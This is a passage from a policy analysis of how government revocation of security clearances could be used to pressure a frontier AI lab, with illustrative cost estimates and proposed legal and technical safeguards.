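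But the number of cleared staff can grow. Classified details may spread into documents that more people need, as in the earlier example of the cooling company. The government could also offer clearances to people who do not handle secrets. The RAND researchers describe an option to clear employees in sensitive roles whose work is not tied to a federal contract but is "of national interest". The lab might then require a clearance for access to the weights, because the federal check is thorough and already available. All 100 people with access would then depend on federal approval, even though the weights were still unclassified.

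A simpler check would create less of this dependence. Under another RAND option, labs would submit names for screening against security databases and receive only a pass or fail. Chemical plants once had to screen staff for links to terrorism in a similar way, and the programme identified at least ten people with suspected links. Managers at an AI lab could treat a fail as a reason to look more closely instead of an order to remove someone. They would still have trouble ignoring it, especially if they could not learn why the person failed.

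Company vetting is one safeguard, but the graded checks described earlier cost money and require staff to disclose a good deal of private information, and a spy with a convincing public history might still pass. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that the NSA's AI Security Center could give labs intelligence about insider threats. This would help, but it would also make company vetting partly dependent on a government agency.

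Company vetting also protects the lab only while its main work involves no secrets.

### Premise 3: officials can withdraw clearances with little review

District judges have blocked blanket suspensions, and individual contractor employees can usually get a hearing. An official who wants to pressure a lab therefore cannot count on a suspension remaining in effect.

Singh replies that officials can avoid much of this review by targeting individuals instead of a whole firm. To pressure the imaginary lab, an official could suspend the clearances of five important engineers, each for a different reason. The official might record something true in each file, such as a debt or a relative abroad, and would leave the lawsuit out of all of them.

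Even an employer that wins in court may have to wait for relief. Singh notes that the first emergency rulings for the law firms blocked other penalties but left the clearance suspensions in force. Perkins Coie got its emergency order in March 2025 but did not win on clearances until May. A lab that lost its security team for those two months might have given in before the ruling.

As a safeguard, Congress could forbid officials to withdraw clearances because a company sued the government, criticised it or refused a commercial demand. Both the employee and the company could ask for a hearing. Justice Byron White suggested part of this in his dissent in *Egan*, the 1988 case about the Navy employee. He thought an agency that feared outside review of a security decision could keep the matter internal but still give the employee a hearing on the reasons.

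A statute could require the hearing within 30 days, before cleared judges who do not report to the agency involved. The agency would have to show that it would have made the same decision without the dispute. Such a law might also help in court, because the judges in *Lee v. Garland* relied partly on the fact that no such law existed. The government would probably answer that Congress cannot limit the president's constitutional power in this way.

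The law would have to let officials suspend a suspected spy at once and hold the hearing afterwards, so the lab could still lose an innocent engineer for a month. Agencies would spend time defending honest decisions, and some employees with real problems would claim retaliation to delay the result.

The ban would not stop officials who had prepared a good pretext. Unless Congress covered these decisions too, officials could also cancel briefings, decide that nobody at the lab needs to know a secret, or let a contract expire. The lab would also have to be willing to accuse an agency whose help it still wanted.

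### Premise 4: the lab cannot soon replace what it loses

Revoking an employee's clearance takes away less than it may seem to. The employee still works at the lab and can use all its unclassified systems, and the repairs the lab made after earlier briefings are still in place. The lab can also buy threat reports and security tests from commercial firms, and leading AI companies exchange information about vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Mitch and colleagues note that exchanges among companies can be faster and more precise than those with the government.

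This objection is convincing if the lab loses only information, because recent threat reports remain useful for a while and the lab has time to find other sources. It is much less convincing if the lab loses a working part of its security. For example, if the alarm that detects large transfers of model weights is classified, the security team has to stop operating it on the day the clearances are revoked.

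The lab could hire people who already hold clearances. According to the Performance Accountability Council, approving the transfer of an already vetted person within the Defense Department takes about two days, compared with eight months for a new Top Secret clearance. Recruiting these people would take longer than approving their transfers. If officials also invalidate the lab's facility clearance, the new employees cannot do classified work there.

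As a safeguard against clearance revocation, the lab could keep an unclassified alarm system alongside the classified one. Staff who lost their clearances could operate it, so the lab would not need a second team. But people who have never seen the classified design should build it, because officials might otherwise argue that it reproduces classified information. The lab should also switch to the backup for a day every few months to check that it works.

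Keeping a backup for the classified system would mean paying for two systems and giving attackers another one to break into. The backup might also be worse, which is presumably why the lab wanted the classified one. However much the lab spent on it, a backup could not replace intelligence, such as a warning that a foreign agency has just recruited one of the lab's suppliers.

### Premise 5: officials would accept the cost

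An agency that relies on a lab's models has a reason not to harm the lab, but this did not protect Anthropic from losing its Pentagon work. Under Secretary Emil Michael said the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" before the dispute. In September, six months after the formal finding against Anthropic, he estimated that about 90% of the military's classified AI work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

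Michael said that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster, though he had an obvious interest in calling the change a success. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That gap reflects the government's software as much as the models, because the official also complained that the government platform could not run agents or connect to email.

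The dispute also hurt intelligence agencies. Parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Officials had just assigned the NSA to measure the cyber abilities of the most advanced models.

The Pentagon now intends to use several companies' models, which is sensible because the best model keeps changing. But this also gives each company less protection, since the Pentagon can drop one and keep working with the others.

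The official who threatens to revoke a lab's clearances may not bear the consequences. One department could revoke them to win an argument, and another would lose the lab's help. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", while Michael insisted that the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) also describes an administration that was not fully aligned.

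Revoking clearances held for security could also harm the whole country if a foreign government stole the weights of a lab that no longer received warnings. This is the best reason for a responsible official not to revoke them. But the theft might come a year later, and it would be hard to prove that a particular briefing would have prevented it. The official could also reduce the risk by continuing to send unclassified warnings.

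Officials might hesitate to revoke clearances because the government needs the labs' help with national security. Los Alamos National Laboratory runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, according to CSIS. In an AI emergency, officials would also need outside experts quickly, and LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) warns that long clearance waits and citizenship rules would get in the way. AI lab engineers who already hold clearances could be among the first people the government calls, so revoking their clearances would make it harder to get help quickly.

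Pressure might also damage what officials want to control. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard points to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people have not written down. If the imaginary lab's best researchers resign because they dislike a deal with the government, they will take that knowledge with them, and officials will have won a concession from a weaker lab.

Officials sometimes back down. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that the administration considered barring foreign employees at American labs from the most advanced models, but left the idea out of the June executive order after companies objected. Labs had a good chance of winning that dispute because the rule would have affected all of them. If officials privately hinted to one lab that it could lose its clearances, that lab would have fewer allies.

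The government also loses nothing if the lab gives in, because it faces the consequences of revoking clearances only when the lab refuses and officials carry out the threat. The threat's initial effect therefore depends on how likely the lab's managers think revocation is. If the real chance is 5% but they think it is 30%, they will give up far more than they need to. If Leicht is right that labs never call the bluff, that would explain why they might not learn the true figure.

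The lab could make its clearances harder to revoke by doing classified work for several agencies, which might then defend it against another agency. But the lab would also lose more if that defence failed. Selling unclassified products to those agencies would be safer, because the lab could win allies without needing more clearances.

### Three illustrations

The next three cases use the imaginary lab, with real processing times but invented sums of money and probabilities. The lab has 2,000 staff and earns $5 billion a year. In each case, officials suspend every clearance at the lab on the same morning, and the lab has to wait for new people to get Top Secret clearances, which currently takes 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs.

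| Who holds clearances | Share of staff | Cleared work lost in 243 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 government-sales staff | 0.5% | 6.7 person-years |
| 40-person security team | 2% | 27 person-years |
| 100 people with access to the weights | 5% | 67 person-years |

The table assumes that officials process all the applications at the same time. Suspended staff could be out for less or more than 243 days, since officials could restore their access the next morning if the lab gave in, or leave the suspensions in place for a year.

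Suppose the government revokes the clearances of ten government-sales staff at a lab with 2,000 employees. The ten must immediately stop attending classified meetings and reading secret requirements. They can still sell the lab's ordinary products to hospitals, banks and civilian agencies, and the other 1,990 employees carry on as before.

If the ten would have brought in $60 million a year from classified work, a gap of 243 days costs the lab about $40 million, or 0.8% of its annual revenue. If their work requires only Secret clearances, the average wait is 197 days and the loss is about $32 million. Hiring salespeople who are already cleared might reduce the loss to about $10 million, if the lab finds them in two months and their clearances transfer in two days.

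Suppose that refusing the official's demand raises the chance of revocation by 25 percentage points compared with giving in. If revocation would cost the lab $40 million, refusing adds $10 million to its expected losses. That might be enough to make the lab drop a minor lawsuit, but not to change how it trains its main model.

In Illustration B, a lab has a 40-person security team. If the team uses its clearances only to read threat reports, all 40 people can keep guarding the lab after their clearances are revoked. They lose new classified warnings for about eight months but can still use unclassified ones.

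If the team's main alarm system is classified, all 40 members must stop using it that day. The other 1,960 employees can keep working, but the lab may have no reliable way to notice a theft. Its managers would have to choose between running the model with weak protection and taking the weights offline.

An unclassified backup would change this. Staffing one monitoring desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four people working 40 hours each. Allowing for holidays and illness, the lab needs about five people per desk. It could staff three desks with 15 of the 40 people and leave 25 to investigate alerts and make repairs. The lab could then continue to train models and serve customers.

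The backup's value depends on how much it reduces the risk of theft. Suppose a theft of the weights would cost the lab $2 billion:

| Protection during the 243 days | Chance of theft | Extra expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Classified system | 1% | None |
| Unclassified backup | 3% | $40 million |
| Neither | 10% | $180 million |

If the difference in the chance of revocation is still 25 percentage points, the backup reduces the value of the threat from $45 million to $10 million. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but a lab could use its own estimates to decide how much to spend on a backup.

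**Illustration C: all 100 people with access to the weights.** Most of the system that protects the weights contains classified components. The lab has replaced the 40 people who could not get clearances, so everyone with access now holds one. When officials suspend those clearances, all 100 must stop working with the weights.

The lab cannot train a new model, repair the current one or install a safety update. The other 1,900 employees can still write ordinary software, talk to customers and keep the accounts. The public service might run for a short time without maintenance, but the lab cannot leave classified equipment without cleared people to look after it, so it may have to switch the service off.

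If the service stays off for 243 days, the lab loses about $3.3 billion in revenue. A competitor that releases a model every four months would release two in that time. Work that needs a whole team would also be delayed longer than the average wait. If each new applicant has a one in four chance of waiting more than 300 days, a team of five has a 24% chance of being fully cleared within 300 days.

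Officials would probably be less willing to do this than to suspend ten salespeople, because millions of users would notice and some would complain to Congress. But even if refusing the demand raises the chance of revocation by only five percentage points, it adds about $166 million to the lab's expected loss, far more than in Illustration A.

Officials would not have to suspend all 100 people. If the 100 work in 20 teams of five, suspending one important person on each team would slow every team while leaving the public service running. Twenty separate suspensions would attract less attention than a shutdown and be harder to challenge in court.

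The lab's best protection would be a sealed copy of the weights outside the classified system. The weights are unclassified, so the lab could keep the copy in a separate vault with ordinary locks and alarms, and train a few uncleared employees to restart the service from it. Without this copy, a lab whose staff had lost their clearances might be unable to get the weights out of the classified system. Keeping a second copy would make the lab less dependent on officials but would somewhat increase the risk of theft.
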